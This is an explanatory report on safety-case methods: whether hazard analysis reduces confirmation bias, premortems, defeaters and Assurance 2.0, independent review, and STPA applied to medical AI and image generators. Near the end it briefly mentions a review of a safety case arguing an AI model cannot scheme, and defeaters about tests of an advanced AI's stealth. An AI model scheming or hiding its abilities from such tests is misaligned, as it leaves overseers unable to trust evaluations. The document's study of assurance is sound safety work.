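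Ahlbrecht and colleagues attach a justification to each assumption in their pattern. They use a peer review to justify the assumption that analysts have found all unsafe control actions. Their software flags reviews that nobody has carried out yet and commands for which the analysts found no unsafe control actions. In their demonstration on a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, they had judged 12 justifications adequate but had carried out only eight.

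This makes it harder to forget a step, but the software can't check how thorough the review was. It would flag a command with no unsafe control actions listed, but not one with two listed when there should be ten. The software can also generate a first draft of the whole safety case from the STPA results. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a correct argument, and that automation may create false confidence.

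A poor hazard analysis can even make a safety case look better. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's analysis of a simple train door found 13 unsafe control actions, which led to dozens of scenarios and dozens of diagrams. If the analysts had found only three, they could have drawn far fewer diagrams and finished the evidence for each one sooner, and a reviewer would have had less to read and probably fewer gaps to point out.

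## Does analysing hazards first reduce confirmation bias?

Gleirscher and Carlan think that building a safety case on a hazard analysis makes it less biased as well as easier to follow. Someone writing a safety case is trying "to show that the system is safe", and so tends to favour evidence of safety. But a safety case built on an earlier FTA, FMEA or STPA starts from evidence that analysts collected while trying "to show that there are hazards".

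Analysing hazards first plausibly reduces confirmation bias, but nobody appears to have tested this in a controlled experiment. The closest evidence comes from accident investigations and psychology experiments on other tasks.

### The student trial

Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of their argument pattern in a safety analysis course with 18 master's students. The students learned FTA, FMEA and STPA, then worked in six groups to analyse anti-lock brakes, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a train door controller. They proposed safety measures for the hazards they found and, after a tutorial on the pattern, wrote a safety argument. Four of the six groups could use the pattern directly to turn their analysis into an argument.

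The trial tested whether trained students could apply the pattern, but six groups are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Four of the six succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The trial provides no evidence about confirmation bias, because every group analysed hazards first and nobody measured whether the students ignored or played down signs of danger.

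The pattern doesn't require the hazard analysis to come first, either. Developers can build the argument while the analysis is still under way, which Gleirscher and Carlan present as an advantage over an earlier pattern. But an engineer who has already written that a train can't leave with its doors open may not look as hard for ways it could happen.

### Four possible effects

A "less biased" safety case could differ from an ordinary one in several ways:

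- It covers hazards that its writers would otherwise have left out.
- Its writers look for, and report, more of the evidence against safety.
- Its writers' confidence matches the facts better, so they are surer about safe systems than about unsafe ones.
- Its reviewers catch more of the remaining errors.

A team could achieve one of these without the others. For example, it could list 50 extra hazards and dismiss them all, or report plenty of bad news and stay just as confident.

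Some indirect evidence suggests that analysing hazards first helps people think of more hazards. It comes mainly from experiments in which people imagine that a plan has failed. This exercise also lowers their confidence, but lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate. The evidence on whether analysing hazards first changes the kind of evidence people gather is limited to one company's experience and a study of training. There is almost no evidence on whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

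### Reasons to expect less bias

People sometimes answer differently when a question is reversed. BlackBerry QNX's programmers admitted to lapses only when asked whether they could think of any. Hobbs describes a similar case involving the document that warns customers about bugs that might affect safety. Engineers would have said that customers received it regularly, but when they deliberately questioned this, they found that the company had not always kept to the schedule. Most of the problems that engineers suggested in this exercise turned out to be unfounded, as you would expect if people were raising doubts freely.

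Psychologists call reversing the question "considering the opposite". BlackBerry's engineers did this while writing the safety case. If reversing the question is enough, developers could reduce confirmation bias without analysing hazards first.

A hazard analysis also prompts analysts to look for hazards even when they have no doubts about the system. An STPA analyst who is sure that the acne AI works well still has to consider when "issue prescription" would be dangerous. Someone writing an argument for the AI's safety could finish it without considering this.

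The analysis can also provide a dated record of the hazards the team identified before it had a claim to defend. If an allergy appears in the hazard log in March but not in the safety case in October, a reviewer can ask why it was left out.

The main benefit of analysing hazards first may be its timing. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) examined the safety work that preceded four accidents. They suggest that when a team lacks the time or money to fix new problems, people may still work diligently but put their effort into supporting what they already believe. Searching for hazards early avoids some of this pressure.

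### Bias within hazard analysis

Gleirscher and Carlan's argument depends on hazard analysts wanting to find hazards, but choosing a method like FTA doesn't ensure that they do. A company may order the analysis because a regulator requires it, and the analysts may expect to find nothing.

Even analysts who want to find hazards have to decide which causes are credible. *Psychology of Decision Making in PHA* (Baybutt, 2015) describes how these judgements can go wrong in process hazard analysis (PHA), which chemical plants use to look for dangerous events. If the facilitator makes the first suggestion, the team may stay close to it. Experienced members may dismiss a combination of failures because they can't remember one like it. The work is often repetitive, and people who get tired stop once they have one good reason for a decision.

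The hazard analysis sessions that are supposed to correct the safety case writers' bias can themselves be biased. Baybutt recommends that facilitators hold back their own views until the team has spoken, and that teams look for evidence against each view as well as for it. *Cognitive Biases in PHA*, from Primatech, the consultancy where he worked, also recommends a devil's advocate, who challenges the team's views even when sharing them. The suggestions are sensible, but neither source reports an experiment on whether they work.

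Practitioners also report that teams resist unwelcome scenarios. *Denial, Delusions and Bias*, a 2023 conference abstract by someone who has led many of these analyses, says team members reject scenarios because "It can't happen here" or because it hasn't happened in twenty years. Teams can also accept a scenario and then play it down. *The Influence of Cognitive and Motivational Biases While Establishing Consensus* (Kang, Sherwin and Tze, 2019) warns that both kinds of bias can distort the risk ranking in a HAZOP. A hazard ranked too low may never reach the safety case.

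The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, may be an example. Analysts had earlier assessed which chemicals could react dangerously, but they relied on a general belief, never checked by experiment, that the reaction behind the explosion couldn't occur. Laboratory tests later found two heat-producing reactions. Primatech's *Can Cognitive Biases Cause Process Safety Incidents?* attributes the mistake to biases such as groupthink. That is possible, but the analysts may simply not have known the chemistry, and a test would have helped in either case.

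Analysts also tend to find the kinds of problems their method focuses on. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, argue that every model of safety draws attention to some problems and away from others. Someone who blames accidents on careless workers will find carelessness. STPA uses a broader model, but its users still look for control problems and may pay less attention to others, such as metal fatigue.

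Structure can even make confirmation bias worse. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) reanalysed a simulator study of five crews of licensed nuclear operators, who faced situations that their written procedures didn't fully cover. The crews showed confirmation bias, and the existence and design of the procedures amplified it. Five crews are a small sample, and operators acting in an emergency are in a very different position from analysts in a meeting, but the study is still a reason not to assume that adding structure reduces bias.

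### When a hazard analysis gives false confidence

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people much more confidence than its findings justify. Several of their examples are hazard or risk analyses.

One is the analysis of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail into a cell and concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. It didn't run the test at the battery's highest operating temperature or on the final design. Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its FTA and FMEA, Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. According to Rae and Alexander, the assessment put the chance of a cell venting with smoke below one in 10 billion flight hours, while Leveson and Thomas quote one in 10 million. Two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 flight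 hours.

Thales used two of the three methods in Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern. But the assessment was meant to demonstrate that the batteries met numerical targets, so the analysts were also trying to show that the system was safe. Each new review made the assumption about the cells look better established, although nobody had retested it.

NASA had identified the hazard that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, but closed the hazard report too easily. A piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. On an earlier flight, foam from the same place had caused the largest area of tile damage seen until then. NASA recorded this as a hazard and then closed the report as an "accepted risk". Later reviewers treated that closure as a reason for confidence.

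Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last, one calculation gave a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area. It left out several known losses and assumed that flights with no record of a loss had none. Investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing foam there. A safety case built on NASA's hazard records could have cited this calculation as evidence for a claim about foam.

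An Australian risk assessment left out a danger that people had already raised. In 2009, the government set up a programme to subsidise home insulation. That February, industry representatives told officials that installers in New Zealand had died while fitting reflective foil. The programme office then held risk workshops and hired outside consultants, but the risk register they finished in April left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died within months of the programme's start, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with the foil.

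The order of work was right in this case, since the workshops came months before any installations. But the office mainly looked for risks to the programme, such as delays, fraud and political embarrassment, and many participants treated installers' safety as the states' responsibility. There was also a written record, but it helps only if someone compares it with the later documents.

A long analysis can also reassure people simply because it is long. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was meant to seal the well in an emergency, had a 472-page risk assessment for its control system alone. It failed in 2010 because the drill pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not cover.

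Columbia also shows that asking people to look for danger can backfire. During the flight, managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous. The engineers had asked for images of the wing, but nobody forwarded the request. Looking for hazards is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of safety if everyone assumes the system is safe until someone finds a hazard. Greenblatt's point about the burden of proof applies here too, since developers can search for danger and still be responsible for showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

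Rae and Alexander chose these accidents because people's beliefs about safety had played a significant part in them. The accidents show that a hazard analysis can create false confidence, but not how often this happens, and the sample excludes hazard analyses that prevented accidents. Rae and Alexander present their explanations as cautious hypotheses. They also cite earlier research suggesting that in about 20% of accidents, analysts failed to identify a hazard that they could reasonably have found. If that is right, better hazard lists would directly address only about a fifth of accidents, though a good hazard analysis can help in other ways.

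Seven conditions have been suggested as causes of false confidence. Starting hazard analysis early helps with some of them, such as the difficulty of responding to bad news and the gap between safety staff and designers. It does little about a shortage of skilled analysts, a focus on compliance, or managers who count an analysis as successful when it finds nothing.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

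In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down possible reasons. Analysts do something similar when they build a fault tree or turn an unsafe control action into loss scenarios.

*The premortem*, an online review of the research, describes the evidence for premortems as thin. It traces the idea to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, later wrote that the exercise improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%, which the study had not shown.

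The most relevant experiment for engineers is one the review attributes to Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams learned to do a premortem and the others learned ordinary brainstorming. All had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which technique each team had used, scored the results.

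The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel judged both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on. This is good evidence that the wording of the task can help experienced people find more hazards. The experiment is more relevant than most laboratory work because it used real teams, an engineering problem and blind judges.

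But both groups were looking for risks. Testing Gleirscher and Carlan's claim would have required some teams to argue that the plan was safe. The experiment therefore can't show that either way of looking for risks is better than writing a safety case and looking for hazards along the way. It does suggest that telling a team the accident has already happened, and then asking for its causes, would be an easy way to improve hazard analysis.

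EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, recommends premortems based on almost eight years of use. In about half a day, its teams identified up to 60 risks and planned how to handle them. That is fast, but it is hard to tell from the number how many of the risks mattered or whether another method would have found them.

### Lower confidence and better confidence

Most of the other experiments measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010), also summarised in *The premortem*, asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

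That recovery in confidence is a concern for safety cases, because their writers also list problems and then describe how they have dealt with them. The renewed confidence is justified if the solutions work, but people may feel reassured even if the solutions fail, because they have taken the dangers seriously.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students, who read a plan for responding to an email about a security breach at their university. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. The premortem group lost more confidence than the others, by 0.81 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few students. In a second experiment with 43 students, group premortems reduced confidence no more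 than individual ones. The researchers had expected groups to do better, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Lowering people's confidence improves their estimates only if they were overconfident. Suppose engineers say there is a 90% chance that each of ten systems is safe, and nine of the systems are. A premortem that lowers their estimate to 60% makes it less accurate. A standard score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Lower scores are better. The engineers score 0.09 at 90% and 0.18 at 60%. If only five of the ten systems were safe, they would score 0.41 at 90% and 0.26 at 60%, so the premortem would have helped.

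Neither experiment on students could show this, because both measured only how much confidence fell. Engineers have the further problem that they often don't find out for years whether a system was safe enough.

Imagining failure in a premortem can also introduce a different bias. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people who did them blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely than other participants to act to improve their results.

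These were individuals recruited online, and most had little control over the outcome they were predicting, so the findings may not apply to engineers who can redesign a product. But a similar problem could easily arise in a hazard analysis. A company that makes an infusion pump might list nurses' mistakes as causes and propose better training, while overlooking the confusing display that led to them. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe a general tendency to explain other people's errors by their character and one's own by circumstances. STPA's emphasis on what each person knew at the time should help, as long as the analysts include their own company in the control structure.

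### Training and competing explanations

Another approach is to teach people about bias directly. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. They analysed complete answers from 56 analysts who assess dangers such as floods and nuclear accidents for a European government, and from 116 master's students. In about 40 minutes of training, participants heard a 15-minute lecture on bias and then worked through a case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

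Participants answered questions before and after the training about which evidence they would use to test an idea. The analysts were less biased than the students at the start. Both groups improved by a similar amount, and the training accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.109). But the analysts were still biased after the training, and their average score stayed above 0.35 on every test, on a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased).

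The study's participants had jobs similar to those of safety engineers, which is unusual in this field. But everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of question. The researchers tested people with a questionnaire soon after the session, so the study doesn't show whether the analysts assessed floods any better the following month. It also tested training rather than hazard analysis. If anything, it suggests that teams could reduce bias somewhat without changing the order of their work.

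The participants also thought they were less biased than average, but how strongly they believed this did not correlate with how biased they were. So if a safety engineer says they have kept an open mind, that is weak evidence that they have.

Intelligence analysts use another technique, called analysis of competing hypotheses. They list several explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and concentrate on the evidence that would rule some out. In the earlier insulin pump example, hot weather and an allergy to the plastic would both explain a rash, so the rash alone doesn't favour either. If patients in an air-conditioned ward developed the rash only under the plastic, hot weather would be a poor explanation. An engineer who had thought only of the weather might never check where the rash appeared.

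This technique suits warning signs that people have already noticed and might explain away. It would be less useful for finding new hazards, because an analyst can't compare explanations that nobody has suggested. Its effectiveness is also uncertain. Heerma van Voss and colleagues say that structured techniques can reduce bias, but that risk analysts haven't widely adopted debiasing methods, possibly because people dispute how well they work.

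### Whether reviewers catch more errors

A prior hazard analysis could help reviewers by giving them something to compare with the safety case. It could also make them less careful, if they treat the hazard list as complete and check only that the argument covers it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Reviewers can find errors without such a comparison. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the argument between two people, who each examined one branch and then criticised the other's work. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and missing side-claims, among other faults. The team did not have a second version of the case, built from a hazard analysis, to review in the same way.

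Bias may not be the main reason reviewers miss bad reasoning. In the 2014 mailing list argument, Ladkin cited a study that he said had established that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. If so, less biased reviewers wouldn't necessarily spot more fallacies, though they might still find more missing hazards.

### What a direct test would involve

An experimenter could give engineering teams the same design documents and the same amount of time. Half the teams would analyse hazards and then write a safety case. The other half would start with the safety claim and look for hazards as they built the argument. Without equal time, the hazard-first teams might do better simply by working longer.

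Some of the systems would have serious flaws known only to the experimenter, and the documents would include a fixed number of unfavourable test results. The experimenter could count how many of the flaws and unfavourable results each safety case mentioned, compare each team's confidence with the facts, and give the cases to reviewers who didn't know how the teams had worked. Another set of teams could start with the safety claim but ask at every step how it might be wrong, as BlackBerry's engineers did. If these teams did as well as the hazard-first teams, the wording of the question would matter more than the order of the analysis.

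Such a test would be expensive because it would need many engineers. A comparison of two approaches needs about 25 teams of four engineers for each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.81 in the premortem experiment. That is about 200 engineers in total, and detecting an effect half as large would require about 800.

Researchers could learn something with less effort by studying ordinary projects. Rae and Alexander suggest looking at how often safety work significantly changes a design or how people operate it. A company could compare this rate between projects that began with a hazard analysis and projects that added one later. The comparison would be imperfect because managers might start the analysis early on projects they already considered dangerous, and a project with few changes might have had a good design from the beginning.

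## Can a safety case be made to look for its own errors?

Developers can also look for errors while they write a safety case, as BlackBerry's engineers did when they asked how each claim might be wrong. Several methods make this routine. The writers record each doubt in the safety case as a defeater, which is a reason why a claim, or the step that supports it, might be wrong. They then have to answer each defeater.

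These methods are good at exposing weak reasoning and weak evidence but worse at finding hazards that nobody has written about, so their developers generally want a hazard analysis as well.

### Attacking a claim or its support

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a weak argument that a drone has enough power for an eight-minute flight, based on how much battery it used in two one-minute flights.

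A critic could attack the conclusion by pointing out that an identical drone ran out of power after six minutes. Engineers call this a rebutting defeater. If the critic is right, the conclusion is probably false, and the developers need a bigger battery or a shorter flight.

The critic could instead use an undercutting defeater, which attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Batteries may drain faster as they empty, so two short flights are weak evidence that the drone can fly for eight minutes. The drone might still last that long, and the developers could find out with a longer test flight. Some authors add undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence itself. For example, the battery meter may have been wrong during both flights.

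### Hawkins's six stages

Hawkins's method makes developers challenge each layer of the argument before they write the next:

1. Write one layer of the argument, such as a claim and the smaller claims beneath it.
2. List the significant ways in which that layer could be wrong.
3. Decide how to answer each challenge.
4. Make the necessary changes, then return to stage 1 for the next layer.
5. Have people outside the development team review the safety case, if possible at several points during development.
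6. Once the system is in use, watch for new evidence against the safety case and update it.

According to Hawkins, people usually look for challenges to a safety case only after it is finished, and leave this to someone other than its developers. The developers can then spend the whole project thinking about how to support their claims, and any serious problem turns up when it is expensive to fix.

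Developers can answer a challenge by showing that it is wrong, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in a doubtful document, relying on how people will operate the system, or monitoring the system in use. Hawkins applies most of these to the insulin pump. One challenge is that users might modify the pump, so that it no longer matches its design document. The developers reply that tests show the pump is tamper-proof. Another is that users might ignore the guide. The developers answer this with training and audits, though some of that evidence won't exist until patients are using the pump.

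Hawkins also raises the challenge that the hazard log may be incomplete, and answers it with the indirect evidence described earlier. Raising this challenge doesn't identify a missing hazard. Anyone who knew about patients' allergies to earlier pumps could have added allergies to the log during the original analysis.

The method also relies on developers to challenge their own work. Hawkins tells them to concentrate on significant challenges and accepts that some layers will have none. This keeps the workload reasonable, but a developer who is sure the system is safe could honestly report no significant challenges. Hawkins has so far illustrated the method only on the simplified pump and leaves trials on complex systems and by independent developers to later work.

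### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) compare defeaters to hazards and want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards. Their method requires developers to consider a counterclaim, the opposite of what they are trying to show, as well as the side-claims described earlier.

Evidence is useful only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the counterclaim is. One measure of this that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is

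(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

In an earlier example with invented numbers, developers could produce a convincing safety case for 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. A convincing case would score only 0.03 as evidence of safety. If they could do so for only 30% of unsafe systems, the score would be 0.52. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually expect developers to calculate such figures, and think rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are enough.

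Considering a counterclaim can improve the claim that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. The counterclaim is that an unreliable system would also pass that many tests eventually if nobody counted its failures. The developers therefore need to claim that the system passed the tests in a row and never failed any others. They may already have the records to support this, but they might not have checked them without considering the counterclaim.

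Developers can go further and write a countercase, a complete assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. This is close to Leveson's proposal that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write the countercase, since it might think of unexpected defeaters. The team's task is easier than the original writers' because it needs only one strong defeater.

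Bloomfield and Rushby worry that an independent team could structure its countercase so differently that its defeaters would be irrelevant to the original. They suggest starting from the original and using its claims as a source of defeaters. However, a countercase built that way could easily repeat the original's omissions. The acne example left out the theft of patients' photographs, and a team working from scratch would be more likely to think of that than a team working through the existing claims. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are.

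### Confidence from removing doubts

In eliminative argumentation, developers become more confident in a claim as they remove reasons to doubt it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein later adapted the idea for assurance cases.

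Suppose a team claims that a drone's battery will last for its mission. The team lists three doubts: the battery meter might be inaccurate, the wind might be stronger than forecast, and the pilot might miscalculate the flight's length. A calibration record removes the first doubt, unless the record is out of date, which is a new doubt the team also has to remove. Flights in strong wind remove the second. The team is now more confident than when it started, but it can't accept the claim until it has also removed the doubt about the pilot's calculation.

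This can produce many doubts. Researchers later tested a language model on part of CERN's safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, and that part had 61 claims and 103 defeaters.

Like an argument built on a hazard log, eliminative argumentation can make a less thorough team look better. A team that thinks of two doubts and removes both has none left, while a more imaginative team that thinks of ten and removes nine still has one. Counting doubts also treats serious and trivial ones alike, so Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence to depend on the severity of the doubts as well as their number.

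Teams can't remove every doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a safety case as incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) show that the probability that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the residual doubts' probabilities. Thirty doubts with a probability of 1% each could therefore leave up to a 30% chance that the claim is false. This limit holds only if the team has identified all the doubts.

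### Independent review

Hawkins includes the fifth stage because outsiders may know of evidence the developers don't and notice assumptions the developers never wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that good external reviewers are a strong defence against confirmation bias, but point out that these reviewers typically work on a safety case only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Wilkinson would add that reviewers need the power to refuse approval.

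Reviews can also be a weak point. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project in which engineers learned, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every result obtained with it. These results were spread over much of the argument, and the diagram did not show that they depended on the same equipment.

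Hobbs and colleagues wrote a program to find such connections. They tried it on an example safety case for a train control system. The case had 42 pieces of evidence, and they recorded details such as who had produced and approved each one and when. The program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on her approvals cut the calculated confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

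Three hours may well be enough to read 29 pages carefully, and the 68% depends on confidence levels that Hobbs and colleagues treat only as starting points. But it is useful to know that so much of an argument relies on one person. Someone analysing the train's hazards probably wouldn't discover this, because the problem is in the evidence and the train itself could be fine.

### Risk cases

The Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues don't say why. The ministry may have thought the idea was unsound, or just that a new name wasn't worth the trouble, so the rejection alone is weak evidence against risk cases.

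Feakins and colleagues cite the rejection to criticise a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, which suggested that people review risk cases alongside safety cases for AI. They correctly point out that the original proposal was for risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But a second document that reviewers read alongside the safety case would be more like Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase than Haddon-Cave's renamed safety case, so the ministry's decision is not much of a reason to dismiss the idea.

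### Evidence that defeaters catch errors

BlackBerry's experience is still the best evidence from a real project, despite the lack of a comparison group.

The 2025 taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues shows what kinds of defeaters people have found. They examined six safety arguments from ten papers and sorted the defeaters into seven categories:

| Category | Example from a drone's safety argument |
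|---|---|
| Faulty logic | The drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well |
| Operating conditions | The battery comes loose during the flight |
| Weak evidence | The tests of maximum wind speed didn't include turbulence |
| Faulty requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Weak design | An electrical short damages the only transmitter |
| Deliberate attack | Someone jams the communications |
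| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The researchers kept only papers that reported defeaters, so the taxonomy can't show how many errors a search for defeaters misses. The last example is true of any drone and gives engineers nothing to fix. Gohar and colleagues intend the categories as a checklist, but they warn that analysts who stick to the checklist may become less creative. They had not yet tested whether it helps.

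Vague defeaters are common enough that the group later proposed a standard form for recording defeaters. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 requirements for a good record, including stating who found the problem, what that person assumed and what risk remains after the fix.

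They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers fill a safety case with minor doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the serious ones. Some tools could encourage this. For example, the software Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop for Assurance 2.0 can report how many defeaters the developers have examined, as a sign of their diligence.

Some writers record serious doubts that they can't yet answer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for an advanced AI system with a table of more than 40 numbered defeaters. One open entry is that the tests of the AI's stealth were deliberately less realistic and didn't separate stealth from other abilities. Another is that the human results used for comparison were noisy and the comparison reverses on two of the five tasks. The writers found their defeaters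 by checking the argument's logic, reviewing defeaters from an earlier case, brainstorming as a group, and following strict rules as they drafted, though only the brainstorming would naturally take them beyond what someone had already written.

### Language models that look for defeaters

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports a test of whether a language model could find the same defeaters as human analysts. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, received one claim at a time from CERN's argument and from an argument about a drone's battery. It fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partially matched others, and missed fewer than 15%. This was impressive for a model that had no description of either system.

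The model also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might drain its battery by having to keep dodging something, such as birds that attack it. But the model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, and the researchers don't report how many suggestions an analyst would have to read to find a useful one.

The model had the most trouble with hidden assumptions. One of CERN's claims relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model accepted the assumption. Newer models might do better, but even a very capable model given only one claim at a time has little chance of noticing that a whole branch is missing.

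Judging a model's suggestions is also difficult. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 171 defeaters that a language model had generated for CERN's system and a car's cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each defeater on how well it described the problem, its location in the argument and the reason it mattered. For the cruise control, they gave the same score for the reason in 42 of 75 cases (56%), while chance agreement would have been about 57%, given how often each expert used each score. On the other measures, their agreement was better than chance but moderate at best.

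Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the experts' scores. They trained it on defeaters that the experts had scored identically, so it may be good at reproducing clear judgements. The software can't be used to determine which expert was right when they disagreed, or whether fixing the problem would make the car safer.

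### Why several authors want both

A defeater has to challenge some part of the argument. In the acne example, a critic could correctly object that the argument's list of losses might be incomplete, but would still have to think of the stolen photographs. A hazard analysis requires the team to ask stakeholders which losses they want to prevent, so someone is more likely to mention privacy.

People can sometimes find a new hazard by challenging a claim, especially its context. The acne pilot is only for adults, so a critic might ask whether anyone else could end up using the cream. That question could lead the critic to think of the patient's 15-year-old brother, whom the illustrative STPA missed.

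A model that Hobbs and colleagues use to combine confidence levels shows why answering defeaters elsewhere can't make up for a poor hazard list. In their example, a claim that the system's hazards are adequately mitigated requires both that the team has found all the hazards and that it has mitigated each one. If both requirements are essential, the model gives

confidence = (1 − *k*) × *x* × *y*,

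where *x* and *y* are the confidence in the two requirements and *k* is the doubt that would remain even if both were certain. Hobbs and colleagues set *k* to 0.1. If a team is only 50% sure that its hazard list is complete, its confidence in the overall claim can't exceed 45%, even if it has answered every doubt about the mitigations.

A hazard analysis can't replace the search for defeaters either, because even a complete list of hazards doesn't protect against a badly calibrated instrument or a test of the wrong software version.

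For these reasons, Hawkins starts with a hazard log and then challenges the argument built on it. Feakins and colleagues write that safety management always begins by defining the system and identifying its hazards. Rohlinger and colleagues cite work by Graydon suggesting that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the hazard analysis outside the argument. The argument uses the resulting list of hazards and cites evidence that a competent team produced the list by accepted methods. They acknowledge that, because nobody can be certain such a list is complete, the argument shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

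Searching for defeaters can also reveal hazards that the hazard analysis missed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a defeater better classed as a hazard if answering it requires changing the system rather than just the argument. The team should then add it to the hazard log and check whether the original analysis missed other hazards for the same reason.

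## What has hazard analysis found in AI systems?

Researchers have applied hazard analysis to medical AI, an image generator, a calendar assistant and coding agents. They have found many plausible causes of harm that testing the AI model alone would miss, such as confusion over who can stop a system. But most worked from public documents or invented examples, and none checked whether the problems they found later caused incidents.

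### Medical AI and image generators

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA on three systems: one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that turns text into pictures for video storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image generator, the team interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. This gave them better information than most studies in this field had.

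Several of the causes the analysis found lay outside the model. A doctor who doesn't understand why the sepsis alarm sounded might order the wrong test, even if the model is accurate. The alarm's role also depends on the hospital. It is advice if doctors can ignore it, but it in effect directs them if the hospital requires them to act on it. A control structure drawn for one hospital could therefore be wrong for another that uses the same software.

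For the image generator, model developers often use data that another team collected earlier, and they may have no way to tell that team about problems. Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining or new uses can change what a system does while its safeguards stay the same. They consider this cause unique to AI, but older systems have the same problem, as the modifications to the Nimrod aircraft show. However, retraining can change an AI's behaviour in ways its developers didn't choose, which makes the change harder to notice.

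*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) identifies five hazards that can arise when doctors use AI to help diagnose disease, including doctors trusting the AI too much, doctors distrusting it, and unclear explanations. The analysis deliberately excludes bad data and faults in the algorithm.

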